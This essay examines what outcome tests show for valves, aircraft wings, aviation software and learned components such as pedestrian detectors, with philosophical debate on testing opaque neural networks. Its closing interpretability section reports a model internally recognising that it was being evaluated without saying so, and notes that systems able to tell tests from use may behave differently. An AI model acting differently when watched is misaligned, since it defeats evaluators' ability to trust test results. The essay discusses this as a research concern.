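# Testing engineered systems by their outputs, in ordinary and extreme conditions, and what such tests show for machine-learning components

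## How engineers test outputs against acceptance limits

In an outcome test, engineers run a system under chosen conditions and judge only its outputs. For example, they might crash a car into a wall and measure the forces on a dummy, or give a program numbers and compare its answers with the correct ones. A performance inspection is a similar test of finished goods, in which someone measures the performance of a unit, or of a sample of units or outputs, and compares the measurements with stated limits. Both methods use an acceptance criterion, the range of results that counts as a pass. Engineers set that range before they start, because someone who has already seen the results could choose limits to fit them.

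Both names are descriptive labels whose usage varies, and the choice of label matters little as long as one knows whether the item was run. IEEE's *Testing*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, says that testing runs the item, applying stimuli and observing responses, while inspection assesses static characteristics. NASA's systems engineering handbook follows the same usage and gives the example of inspecting a safety pin to see whether its flag carries the right words. For engineers who speak this way, "performance inspection" is close to a contradiction, since an item that is not running has no performance to measure. GlobalSpec's *System Verification* notes that some engineers count analysis, demonstration and examination as kinds of test, whereas the US military standard MIL-STD-961E treats all of them, including testing, as kinds of inspection. At the telephone-equipment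 maker Western Electric, *Inspection Procedures* counted only checks by the formal inspection department as inspection, and excluded sorting by the shop's own staff.

### A relief valve, step by step

A pressure-relief valve on a boiler or tank opens when the pressure inside gets too high. Suppose a valve must open at 10 bar, plus or minus 3 percent. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets the same tolerance for safety relief valves, except at low pressures.

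Three percent of 10 bar is 0.3 bar, so the valve passes if it opens between 9.7 and 10.3 bar. The range is limited on both sides because a valve that opens late endangers the tank, and one that opens early wastes the contents and may stop the plant. Under the same regulation, a valve with adjustable closing must also shut again before the pressure falls below 9.5 bar, which is 5 percent under the set point, and the closure must be "clean and sharp". A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's output is right or wrong. For the opening pressure, the oracle is a calibrated gauge and two limits, but "clean and sharp" has no numerical limit, so an engineer has to judge it.

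The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the valve to work, say temperatures from −20 to 120 °C and up to five years of service. The operational profile describes how often each of those conditions arises in use. Most of these valves will spend their lives at moderate temperatures, and only a few will ever face −20 °C in their fifth year. Testers who sample conditions in proportion to the profile can estimate how often the valve will fail in use, and reliability calculations start from that estimate. To look for failures, testers instead choose conditions at the extremes of the domain.

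An edge case is a condition at or near the extreme of one parameter, though many engineers use the phrase for anything rare and difficult. In a corner case, several parameters have unusual values at once. The valve has one ordinary condition (new, at 20 °C), three edge cases (cold, heat, age) and two corner cases (cold with age, heat with age). The list is short only because few parameters vary. Ten parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum, would give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, corners.

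The engineers then mount a valve on a rig, raise the pressure slowly and note the pressure at which it opens. For the aged conditions they use valves back from five years of service. Some illustrative readings:

| Condition | Opening pressure (bar) | Within 9.7 to 10.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C, new | 10.02 | yes |
| −20 °C, new | 10.11 | yes |
| 120 °C, new | 9.82 | yes |
| 20 °C, five years old | 10.15 | yes |
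| 120 °C, five years old | 9.96 | yes |
| −20 °C, five years old | 10.36 | no |

Cold alone adds 0.09 bar to the ordinary reading, and age alone adds 0.13. If the two effects summed, the old valve in the cold would open at 10.24 bar and pass. It opens at 10.36, so each condition increases the other's effect, which testing one extreme at a time could not have revealed. In the heat, the effects of temperature and age nearly cancel.

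The valve fails the test because it opened late. The late opening is a failure, meaning wrong behaviour, and the fault is the defect that caused it, perhaps a seal material that stiffens in the cold and grips a worn seat. The same fault was present in all six tests but caused a failure in only one. The makers can change the seal and repeat the tests, or they can shrink the operating domain, for instance by requiring replacement after three years in cold climates. Moving the limit to 10.4 bar would defeat the purpose of setting it.

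In practice, a bench test can check the set pressure only at ambient temperature, as one engineer points out in the forum thread *Set Pressure Tolerance for Pressure Relief Valves*. For a valve that will run hot, the technician therefore aims for the cold differential test pressure, which includes the manufacturer's allowance for the service temperature. The claim that the valve will open at 10 bar when hot then depends on that allowance as well as on the test.

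Testing outputs against acceptance limits is a form of verification, the check that a product conforms to its stated requirements. Validation is the check that the product does what its users need where they will use it. NASA's handbook describes verification as checking whether the makers realized the product right, and validation as checking whether they realized the right product. A valve required to open at 10 bar passes verification if it does so, but it fails validation if it is meant to protect a tank that bursts at 9 bar. Assurance is the broader work of giving people good grounds for confidence in a product. It draws on test results, analysis and inspection, which engineers in safety-critical industries often present in a structured argument called an assurance case.

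### Every valve, or a sample

Engineers can judge a design by running six tests on a few specimens, but the results reveal little about any one valve from the production line, which may have a badly wound spring. NASA therefore runs two separate test programmes. Qualification tests each design once, at the extremes of its environment, to show that it works there with the expected margins. Acceptance testing repeats a smaller set of checks on every flight unit to show that its workmanship matches the qualified design.

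A space agency builds few units and can afford to test each one. A factory that ships tens of thousands of valves may not be able to afford that, and if the test destroys the valve, testing every one would leave none to sell. NIST, the US standards institute, describes acceptance sampling as a compromise between checking everything and checking nothing. Inspectors test a random sample from a batch, count the defective items, and use that count to accept or reject the whole batch.

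Some bad batches get through, and a short calculation gives the chance. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is defective, the probability of finding exactly *d* defectives in a sample of *n* is

$$P(d) = \frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\,p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$$

and the batch passes whenever *d* is no greater than the number the plan allows. The worked plan in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* takes 52 items and allows three defectives. Let one valve in ten be bad. The chance of finding none in the sample is 0.4 percent, of finding one 2.4 percent, of two 6.8 percent and of three 12.7 percent. These add up to 22.3 percent, so a batch with a tenth of its valves defective passes more than one time in five. At 5 percent defective it passes 74 percent of the time, and at 1 percent almost always.

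Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the rejected batches. If the factory checks every item in them and replaces the defective ones, then under NIST's plan the average share of defective items shipped never exceeds about 3.7 percent, however many the factory produces. This requires more labour as quality falls. For batches of 10,000, inspectors check an average of about 750 items per batch when 3 percent are defective, and nearly 7,800 when 10 percent are. NIST also warns that such a plan is meant for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating how good it is. A pass therefore shouldn't be quoted as a measured defect rate.

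### Normal and abnormal inputs in aviation software

Copies of a program do not vary as valves do, so testers have no reason to sample them and put all their effort into choosing inputs. The main guidance for software on aircraft is DO-178C, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) dates to December 2011. Under DO-178C, as quoted by the European standards body EUROCAE, a test case consists of inputs, execution conditions and expected results. The tester must have the expected results, which are the oracle, before running the test.

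DO-178C has separate sections for normal-range and robustness test cases. *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report (Cantone, 2020), explains that for numerical inputs, normal-range tests use valid values, including those at the boundaries, while robustness tests use invalid ones. In both kinds of test, the tester divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes, within which testing one member is as good as testing any other, and tries one input from each class.

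Suppose a small program opens the relief valve instead of a spring, and its pressure sensor can report anything from 0 to 16 bar. The valid inputs fall into two classes, below 10 bar, where the valve should stay shut, and 10 bar or above, where it should open. Normal-range tests would try values such as 5 and 13 bar, then the boundary values of 0, just under 10, exactly 10, and 16 bar. Robustness tests would feed in −1 bar, 40 bar, or a signal that is not a number. Some activities in DO-178C are less obvious. *DesCert* (2022) lists attempts to make a program loop repeat an out-of-range number of times and, for functions that involve time, such as filters and delays, tests of the protection against arithmetic overflow, where a running total becomes too large for the space reserved for it.

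In these terms, the valve's cold and heat tests were normal-range tests, because −20 and 120 °C are boundary values inside the operating domain. A robustness test would go outside that domain, perhaps to 200 °C.

A tester can judge the response to −1 bar only if somebody has written down what the right response is. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) reports that some developers working under the previous edition, DO-178B, treated robustness tests as an addition to the tests that came from the requirements. DO-178C rules this out by requiring every test, normal or robustness, to come from a requirement. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) adds that testers must derive these tests only from the requirements, without using the program's internal structure. Testers therefore don't need to know much about how the software works, but they can't use this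 method where a requirement is missing.

### A component that learned its behaviour from data

A machine-learning component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a designer. A common example is the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one such detector from requirements to test plan. It is part of SMIRK, a braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar picks up an object less than four seconds from collision, the detector receives the camera image and reports whether it contains a pedestrian. If the detector reports one and two further checks pass, the car brakes.

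Like the valve makers, the developers began with an operating domain. They deliberately kept it small, limiting it to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They then generated data by simulating eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, each in 616 scenarios of walking across or along the road. Images of three figures, a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in a business suit, became the development data. The developers fitted the model to about four fifths of these images, the training data. They used the rest to choose how confident the model must be before it reports a pedestrian. (Machine-learning engineers call this second portion "validation" data, which is unrelated to validation in NASA's sense.) The developers used two more figures for their own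 tests. The last three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, formed a held-out test set, meaning data that play no part in building the model. Engineers from a different company, who had not worked on the development, led the final tests on this set.

The main acceptance criterion was an accuracy of 93 percent for pedestrians within 80 metres, where accuracy is roughly the share of cases the detector gets right. Two other limits allowed the detector to miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres and to raise at most one false alarm per thousand images.

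Testing a machine-learning component follows much of the valve procedure, with a stated domain, a limit fixed in advance, a run under chosen conditions and a decision at the end. The held-out set serves as the factory's sample, with images in place of valves and wrong answers in place of defectives. The same binomial formula applies if the images are a random draw from the conditions of use. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, suggest that a criterion can include a level of confidence, for example 99.9 percent confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95 percent. Such a figure applies to the kind of input in the sample and may not hold if the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing, which engineers call distribution shift. SMIRK's catalogue has no girls and no female road workers,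 so the tests gave no direct evidence about either.

Unlike the valve, which had to keep every reading within the limits, a detector may miss seven pedestrians in a hundred and still pass. Jöckel and colleagues argue that this kind of criterion is unavoidable because nobody can fully specify the relation between input and output for such a component, so requirements on its correctness have to be stated as probabilities.

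That missing specification is the largest gap. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the framework that SMIRK's developers followed, has a sample requirement that the component, when 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position, but the requirement doesn't define "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be, and cite evidence that rules only partly capture such human categories and that people also need examples. A training set supplies examples, but they deny that it can replace a specification, because a specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases and a finite training set is not guaranteed to represent them all.

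They also judged which of the methods recommended by the car-safety standard ISO 26262 remain usable when either a specification or an interpretable model is missing, weighting each method by the strength of its recommendation. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable. With a readable implementation but no specification, 52 percent do. These figures are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they fit the aviation rules, which suggest that engineers can test outputs without seeing inside the system but are badly limited without a statement of what the outputs should be.

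The oracle is a label instead of a definition, usually one that a person has attached to each image. Labeling was easier for SMIRK's developers because the simulator records exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian. They still had to choose a rule for what counts as a correct detection. The model draws a box around the pedestrian, and the detection is correct if the overlap between that box and the true one is at least half of the total area the two cover. Borg and colleagues show a detection that scores 0.4 and so counts as an error, although braking for whatever was in the box would have been right.

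The other gap is the list of parameters. Cold, heat and age were easy to think of for the valve. For tests of the complete braking system, Borg and colleagues listed six parameters: the pedestrian's starting point, distance, speed, crossing angle and appearance, and the speed of the car. They split each into a few values, which gave 2,430 combinations, and cut these to 25 scenarios chosen so that every pair of values would occur together at least once. Five of the six parameters are positions, angles and speeds, which have extremes in the ordinary sense. The values for appearance are six figures from a catalogue, and there is no scale on which a child is more extreme than a construction worker. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, would add illumination, which ranges from dim to bright, as well as occlusion (how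 much of the person is hidden), the density of pedestrian traffic, and variations in clothing, which have no such scale.

It is also unclear when such a list is complete. Jöckel and colleagues observe that listing the influences takes expert knowledge and that developers often skip this step, so a test set for a traffic-sign reader may contain too few signs under snow, or none. Equivalence classes do not obviously help. For ordinary programs, Cantone suggests treating two inputs as equivalent if they send the program down the same path through its code. But a typical neural network carries out the same sequence of arithmetic for every image, so this rule would put all images in one class.

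The procedures also differ after a failed test. The valve makers traced the late opening to a seal, and they can test the new design on the same rig under the same six conditions. Jöckel and colleagues write that a wrong answer from a trained model has no equivalent of a fault that a developer could locate and repair. The developers have to build a new model, and they need a new test set because what they learned from the old one could influence the new model.

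## Why a passed test can speak for untested conditions

The new relief valve opened at 10.02 bar at 20 °C and at 9.82 bar at 120 °C, and nobody tested it at 70 °C. An engineer would expect it to open there at about 9.92 bar, halfway between the two readings, because a steel spring loses stiffness gradually as it warms, so the pressure needed to lift it also falls gradually. Engineers know of nothing else in the valve that changes abruptly between 20 and 120 °C. Without this knowledge, the two readings wouldn't justify the expectation, since any number of curves pass through two points and some go outside the limits in between. The reading at −20 °C, 10.11 bar, lies on nearly the same line as the other two.

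Engineers can also use the same knowledge to tell when not to extrapolate from a test. Rubber seals stiffen rather suddenly below a temperature that depends on the compound. An engineer who knows this would not assume that a rubber-sealed valve that worked at −20 °C will also work at −40 °C.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, turns this habit into a general account of testing. On his view, engineers test a device to confirm a theory of it, where a theory is anything that lets them predict the output for a given input. The tests raise confidence in the theory, and the theory covers the cases that were not tested. If ten tests showed only that the device handles those ten cases, testing would be very inefficient, because the device will have to handle thousands of others. A theory can also support general negative claims, such as that a steam locomotive hardly ever leaves its rails.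 An argument that the locomotive is safe therefore doesn't have to consider how it behaves on streets, fields or beaches.

One can write such a theory as a conditional:

$$\text{for every situation } x \text{ and device } a:\quad E(x,a)\wedge D(a)\;\Rightarrow\;R(x,a)$$

Here *E* means that conditions lie within the operating domain, *D* that the device matches its design, and *R* that it meets its requirements. The word "every" extends the claim to untested cases, so no number of passed tests can prove it. A single failure shows that something was wrong, though not always the theory. When the old valve opened late in the cold, the specimen might not have matched its drawings, the theory might have been wrong about cold and age, or the requirement might have been stricter than the tank needed.

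In practice, engineers split the conditional into two parts. They predict the behaviour from the design, and use validation to show that this behaviour is what the user needs.

The argument from a passed test to an untested condition then looks like this:

1. Known laws govern how the device responds to the conditions it will meet.
2. Engineers know the ways in which it can fail.
3. Between tested conditions the response changes smoothly, or jumps only where they can predict a jump.
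4. They can identify the worst conditions in advance.
5. The device passed in those conditions.
6. Therefore it will pass in the milder ones.

Only the fifth line comes from the test rig. The first four come from the engineers' prior knowledge, which the test may show to be wrong.

### A wing bent until it breaks

The strength test of an airliner's wing relies heavily on that prior knowledge. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, part of the European rules for large aeroplanes, defines the limit load as the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Multiplying it by a safety factor, normally 1.5, gives the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. To test a new design, the makers usually put a full-size airframe in a rig and bend its wings.

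A wing in service will meet countless combinations of speed, weight, fuel and gust, and the test rig reproduces only a few of them. The test result extends to the rest because the laws of elasticity relate the load on a wing to the stress at each point in it. Engineers also know the ways overloaded metal fails, such as stretching, buckling or tearing at a joint, and that stress grows steadily with load until such a failure begins. More load is worse than less, so a wing that holds at 1.5 times the limit load will also hold at 1.2 times.

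Finding the worst case still takes care, because the load that is worst for the inner wing may not be worst for the tip. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), the American guidance, therefore allows a test to combine several load cases, each critical for a different part of the structure. The test also reveals only the kinds of failure it can set off. One pull on the wing, however hard, would not expose fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. When fittings in the wings of the Airbus A380, a very large airliner, later developed cracks, EASA attributed them to fatigue that began where local stress was high.

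Regulators have written this dependence on theory into their rules. The FAA considers proof by test alone impractical in most cases, so much of the evidence comes from analysis. For a complex structure, this usually means a finite element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and calculates the forces among them. The FAA considers such a model reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it. The amount of new testing required depends on how much the new structure differs from ones already tested. If an aircraft gets heavier and the designers thicken some parts but keep the materials and layout, the old tests may be enough, whereas a change in rib spacing may require new ones.

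Makers may also do without the analysis, but where a flight load has only one path through the structure, the FAA then wants them to raise the test loads to allow for variation in materials. For metals the default increase is 15 percent, which brings the required strength to 1.5 × 1.15, or about 1.73, times the limit load.

Engineers also have to determine the loads, and they do this partly by explicit extrapolation. EASA wants makers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, but in general only up to about 80 percent of the limit load, provided that the measurements vary enough to support extrapolation to the full load. Pilots don't have to seek out gusts, because nobody can produce a gust of a chosen speed. If the measurements and calculations disagree, and especially if the calculated loads are too low, EASA tells makers to find the faulty part of the analysis instead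 of applying a blanket correction factor. Such a factor could make the calculations match every measurement without giving any reason to trust them under other conditions. If the error varies with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, for example, makers should re-examine how the analysis treats that speed.

The best-known case of relying on the calculation came in February 2006 (on the 14th, going by AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service*, 2006), when a wing ruptured as Airbus was loading the A380's test airframe in Toulouse. According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, the wing broke between the two engines, at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, in a test that bent it by 7.4 metres. The wing failed the acceptance criterion, but Alain Garcia, who ran engineering at Airbus, took the result as evidence for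 the finite element model. Airbus had trimmed the wing's weight until the model showed no margin left at 1.5, and the wing had broken within about 3 percent of that figure. Airbus would now use the result to calibrate the model, and use the model to prove the strength of the wings on production aircraft.

Garcia had an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A model that predicts the wing will break at 1.5, and is off by 3 percent, has passed a harder test than one that predicts "1.5 or more" for a wing that then holds. A wing that holds might have a great deal of spare strength, for reasons the model got wrong. The A380's wing fell short of its requirement, but the model's prediction of how it would behave was nearly right.

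Garcia also expected "essentially no modifications" to production aircraft, but Kingsley-Jones, reporting from the Airbus wing plant at Filton, found the company fitting an interim strengthening package while it was still analysing the rupture in detail. *A380 modification because of the test results*, a forum thread that reproduces a trade-press report, puts the added weight at 30 kg per aircraft, in strips and bolts that reinforce the stringers, the stiffeners running along the wing.

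Airbus did not plan to break a strengthened wing. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its parent company EADS, told reporters that the test "will not be redone", according to Flight International. An Airbus engineer told Kingsley-Jones that EASA had reviewed the analysis and approved the approach, and would approve the modifications in the certification papers. According to a post on a system-safety mailing list, *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, Airbus managed without repeating the destructive test. The case that the strengthened wing would hold at 1.5 times limit load therefore rests on a calculation based on one test, in which a weaker wing broke.

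The FAA later stated the general principle that, after a break below ultimate load, the need for further testing depends on how well the makers understand the failure and how far the test validates their analysis. Boeing's 787 needed further testing. In May 2009, as Aerospace Testing International recounts, the carbon-fibre layers at the join between wing and body began to separate just above the limit load, which Boeing's models had not predicted. Engineers redesigned the join, adding fittings at 34 places, and Boeing bent the wings again, to the limit load that November and to the ultimate load in March 2010. The accuracy of the models was not the only difference from the A380, since the 787 had failed at a much lower load and in a less familiar material. But Boeing probably could not have offered a calculation in place of the second test, because the same kind of calculation had just failed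 to predict the problem.

### A multiplier made of unexplained answers

The 787's engineers had a theory that was wrong in one place. Worden asks what a test is worth when there is no usable theory. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a very large stored table of unknown origin. Testers try 120 multiplications and all the answers are right. Does this justify trusting the program with the next multiplication?

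Worden thinks not. The only theory of this device is the table itself, and from a list of separate facts nobody can deduce anything about the entries that remain unread. People trust a pocket calculator because it follows a procedure that someone can prove correct for every pair of numbers, and testing confirms that it does follow the procedure. (The second half matters, as Intel found when missing table entries made its Pentium processor divide wrongly.)

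In a footnote, Worden considers the Bayesian reply that testers could start with some probability that the table is entirely correct and raise it with each right answer. He answers that nobody knows the starting probability of so complex a theory. It could be tiny, and in his view testers could then never raise it close to 1, however many right answers they saw.

Some arithmetic helps here. Let π be the starting probability that every entry is right, and suppose that otherwise a share *q* of the entries is wrong. A correct table passes *n* random tests for certain, and a faulty one passes with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* passes the odds in favour of the correct table are

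$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-q)^n}$$

If π is one in a million and *q* is 1 percent, 120 passes multiply the odds by 3.3, leaving the probability that the table is correct at only about one in 300,000. But 1,900 passes bring it above 99 percent. For any starting probability above zero and any fixed share of errors, some finite number of tests is enough, so the footnote claims too much. Worden has a stronger case if nobody can say how small π or *q* might be. With *q* at one in a million, reaching 99 percent takes more than 18 million tests, and if only one entry is wrong, testers would have to read nearly the whole table.

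He also sets a standard that few engineers need. A user may be content with a multiplier that is hardly ever wrong, and a long run of random tests without failure puts an upper bound on its error rate for inputs drawn in the same way. Such testing requires no theory of how the multiplier works, but it does not show which inputs produce the errors.

The table is disqualified because its entries may be unrelated, not really because of its size. If each entry were right or wrong independently of the others, like tosses of a coin whose bias the testers already knew, 120 right answers would not change the probability that the next one is right. Earlier successes count only if the entries might have something in common, for instance if somebody filled in the table using a multiplier that worked. The valve's readings at 20, 70 and 120 °C are connected because the same steel spring produces them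 all.

### Whether a neural network is like the table

Worden holds that a large neural network is like the table. Billions of connection weights determine its output, so a theory of the network would be a list of those weights, and the only way to predict an output from the list would be to run the network on that input. Nobody could deduce anything about a whole set of inputs, according to Worden, because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. A network that passes a test has therefore passed that test "and nothing more". Further training only adds to what the theory must describe. Worden considers this limit permanent and believes that neither future engineers nor a superintelligent AI could overcome it.

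Worden's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of weights. Nobody could calculate the paths of the more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules in a litre of air, but a one-line equation relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. The same is true of his locomotive, which he calls a complex machine from which engineers can "factor out some simplicity". His conclusion requires a much stronger premise, that no simple regularity connects a network's inputs and outputs at any level of description. He does not argue for that premise, and it is not obviously true.

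The comparison with the table also underrates the network, because training fits a single set of weights to all the examples together instead of filling in each answer separately. The answers have a common source, so success on some inputs can count as evidence about others. This is why a held-out test set is worth running. But nobody knows exactly what the common source is. A detector may have learned something about human bodies or about the backgrounds people usually stand in front of, and a test set with the usual backgrounds would not distinguish the two.

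Worden is closer to right about small changes. Most networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input moves the output scores only slightly, but that change may be far smaller than a person would notice. For the new valve, each degree of warming makes a difference of about 0.002 bar, so an engineer can work out how many degrees it would take to reach the limit. Developers of large image models seldom have a proven figure of this kind that is tight enough to be useful.

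More load is always worse for a wing, so a wing that passes at the extreme load will also pass at any lower load. The conditions a pedestrian detector faces have no such order. Dusk makes a person harder to see, but a detector that succeeds at dusk may still fail at noon, when there are hard shadows that were absent at dusk. A good result in extreme conditions is therefore just one more sample for the detector, and it doesn't cover other conditions as it does for a wing.

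### How much understanding the argument needs

Requiring a complete account of the mechanism before extrapolating would also rule out much ordinary engineering. EASA acknowledges that some methods for predicting the loads from buffeting, the shaking caused by disturbed airflow, have "very little theoretical foundation" or simply extrapolate flight measurements. For the buffeting that comes with a stall, it asks aircraft makers to collect enough measurements to develop a reliable method. Many engineers also use tables of material strength, measured by pulling samples apart, without being able to derive the figures from physics.

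Engineers can do without a full mechanism if they know a regularity and its range (these alloys, up to this stress, between these temperatures) and have a reason to think the next case falls inside that range. If they find that the range was too wide, they may narrow it, as the valve's makers could by replacing valves sooner in cold climates. In engineering, this repair is acceptable as long as the remaining range is still useful and the exception has a basis beyond the one bad result. Philosophers of science distrust such repairs because someone who answers every refutation with a new exception can protect any theory.

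The repair requires a description of the conditions to exclude. A maintenance crew can act on "old and cold". But suppose a detector misses thirty pedestrians in its test set. The developers can exclude similar cases only if they can describe what the thirty have in common, in terms that a driver or another sensor could recognize on the road. If the thirty have nothing visible in common, the developers know how often the detector fails but not which conditions to exclude.

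In *How Scientists Are Brought Back into Science*, the philosopher Mieke Boon (2020) grants that machine learning is useful for prediction, classification and finding patterns. But she argues that it does not give people knowledge they can understand and use for other tasks, such as analysing a problem or designing an intervention. Her subject is whether machines could replace scientists, but test engineers have similar tasks. To choose a worst case or explain a failure, they need knowledge they can reason with, and a trained model's correct answers do not provide it.

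The developers of a detector know from optics what failing light does to an image, and from geometry how large a child appears at 50 metres. They have laws for everything up to the camera, and for the car's brakes after the decision, but not for how the detector gets from the image to its answer.

Worden proposes enclosing the network in an outer system that engineers understand and that can veto the network's outputs. They could then say of the whole system that it doesn't matter what the network does as long as some condition holds. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has a modest version of this, in which the car brakes only if a radar contact and two further checks support the detector's report. This protects against some false alarms, but it doesn't help a pedestrian whom the detector misses, because there is then no report to veto. An outer system that caught those cases would have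 to recognize pedestrians itself, and it isn't clear how anyone would build one without another learned component.

Worden also allows that some networks are fit for use. His examples include a driverless taxi with better expected safety than human drivers, provided that nobody can sabotage it, and a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors in the same circumstances. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his main claim. Nobody can work out a taxi's expected safety from its weights or from the world model that he would put around it. That safety has to be estimated by counting accidents over many journeys and assuming that future journeys will be similar, which means extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones.

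### Drugs, trials and reliable processes

Medicine routinely relies on that kind of evidence, and Alex London (2019) uses this fact to make the main argument against views like Worden's. Ratti and Zuchowski set out his reasoning in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. What they know is largely that patients who take a drug tend to get better, and much of this knowledge has little theory behind it. They rely on the drugs because randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results, can show that a drug works without showing how. Machine-learning models are opaque and associative in much the same way, so London argues that people may accept them on the same kind of evidence.

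This is a strong reply to the demand for a mechanism. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that the action of some molecules, with millions of interacting parts, may be as far beyond human understanding as a trained network. They also report that the comparison has influenced practice, as in a randomized trial of AI-supported mammography.

They doubt, however, that it works as a proof. London's inference is valid only if the features that drugs and models share are what make trials a suitable test. Those features are opacity and the lack of a theory, and they don't imply that a trial will work. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs despite these features, but the fact that models share them isn't enough to show that trials will work for models too.

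Ratti and Zuchowski therefore prefer to read the comparison as what they call a generative analogy, which suggests a way of doing research without predicting the result. Their example is physicist George Gamow's proposal in the 1950s to treat the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, with a four-letter alphabet for DNA and a twenty-letter alphabet for proteins. The proposal gave biologists an approach to try but did not guarantee that they would find a code.

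Their examples of errors in medical models show where the comparison is weak. A model that reads scans may rely on a non-medical mark that happened to accompany the disease in its training images, and people usually discover this only once the model begins to misclassify. Or a model may learn to recognize COVID-19 from a cough, a fever and a lost sense of smell, and then get worse as the virus mutates and the symptoms change. Someone who knew that the model used those symptoms could anticipate this, but if the model is opaque, perhaps nobody knows.

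Drugs can have this problem too, since bacteria evolve resistance and an antibiotic that did well in its trial can become useless. But doctors know about resistance and watch for it. Drug trials also rest on more theory than the word "atheoretic" suggests. Chemists can verify that next year's tablets contain the same molecule. Physiology gives some reason to expect that patients outside the trial will respond much as those inside it did, and some idea of who might not, such as people with failing kidneys. A drug trial therefore establishes a regularity whose range is roughly known. A trial of a model that reads scans can also establish a regularity, but it is less clear whether anyone could state its range. A new scanner or a different mix of patients might matter a great deal or not at all.

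Reliabilism, a position in the theory of knowledge, offers a more general defence. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Juan Durán has applied the idea to computers, and Ratti and Zuchowski intend their account to be compatible with his. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation whose workings they cannot follow, if the process behind it is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for that reliability: verification and validation, checks that the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

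This means an engineer has to show only that the component usually gets from the image to the right answer, without explaining how. The engineer still needs evidence about untested cases, because "reliable" refers to future uses as well as past ones. Of the four sources, only the history of successes and failures can accumulate without anyone understanding the subject. Checking whether results hold after a change requires judging which changes are worth making, and experts on pedestrians or tumours don't necessarily know how a network classifies them.

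In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Eamon Duede examines what could justify belief in that reliability. He doesn't deny that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning (large neural networks with many layers). He observes that they rely on instruments and on human experts for different reasons, and argues that the justification for relying on deep learning can't be reduced to either kind. Reliance on a thermometer is easy to justify because there is a theory of how mercury expands. An expert can give reasons that colleagues can examine. A network that is right nine times in ten comes with neither such a theory nor such reasons, and Duede concludes that philosophers still have to work out what justifies expecting it to remain that accurate.

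### How much of a network people can understand

All of this would matter less if researchers could produce the missing theory. Their main attempt has been interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic originally aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into components that people can interpret and describing how they combine to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and toward problems it could attack directly.

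Two leading teams have thus turned away from the project that would have answered Worden most directly, though they have not shown that it is impossible. Lindsey's reasons for the change include the needs of current safety work, such as investigating models that attacked real computer systems. Another is a concern that people will learn less from reading a model's outputs and written reasoning as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That concern also applies to outcome tests, which judge a system by its outputs.

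Partial readings of a network can be useful in the meantime. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as an evaluation, although its output did not mention this.

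A wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, and engineers rely on this when they extrapolate from a rig test. If a system can tell a test from ordinary use, they have to establish that it behaves the same way in both. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly might help, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them.

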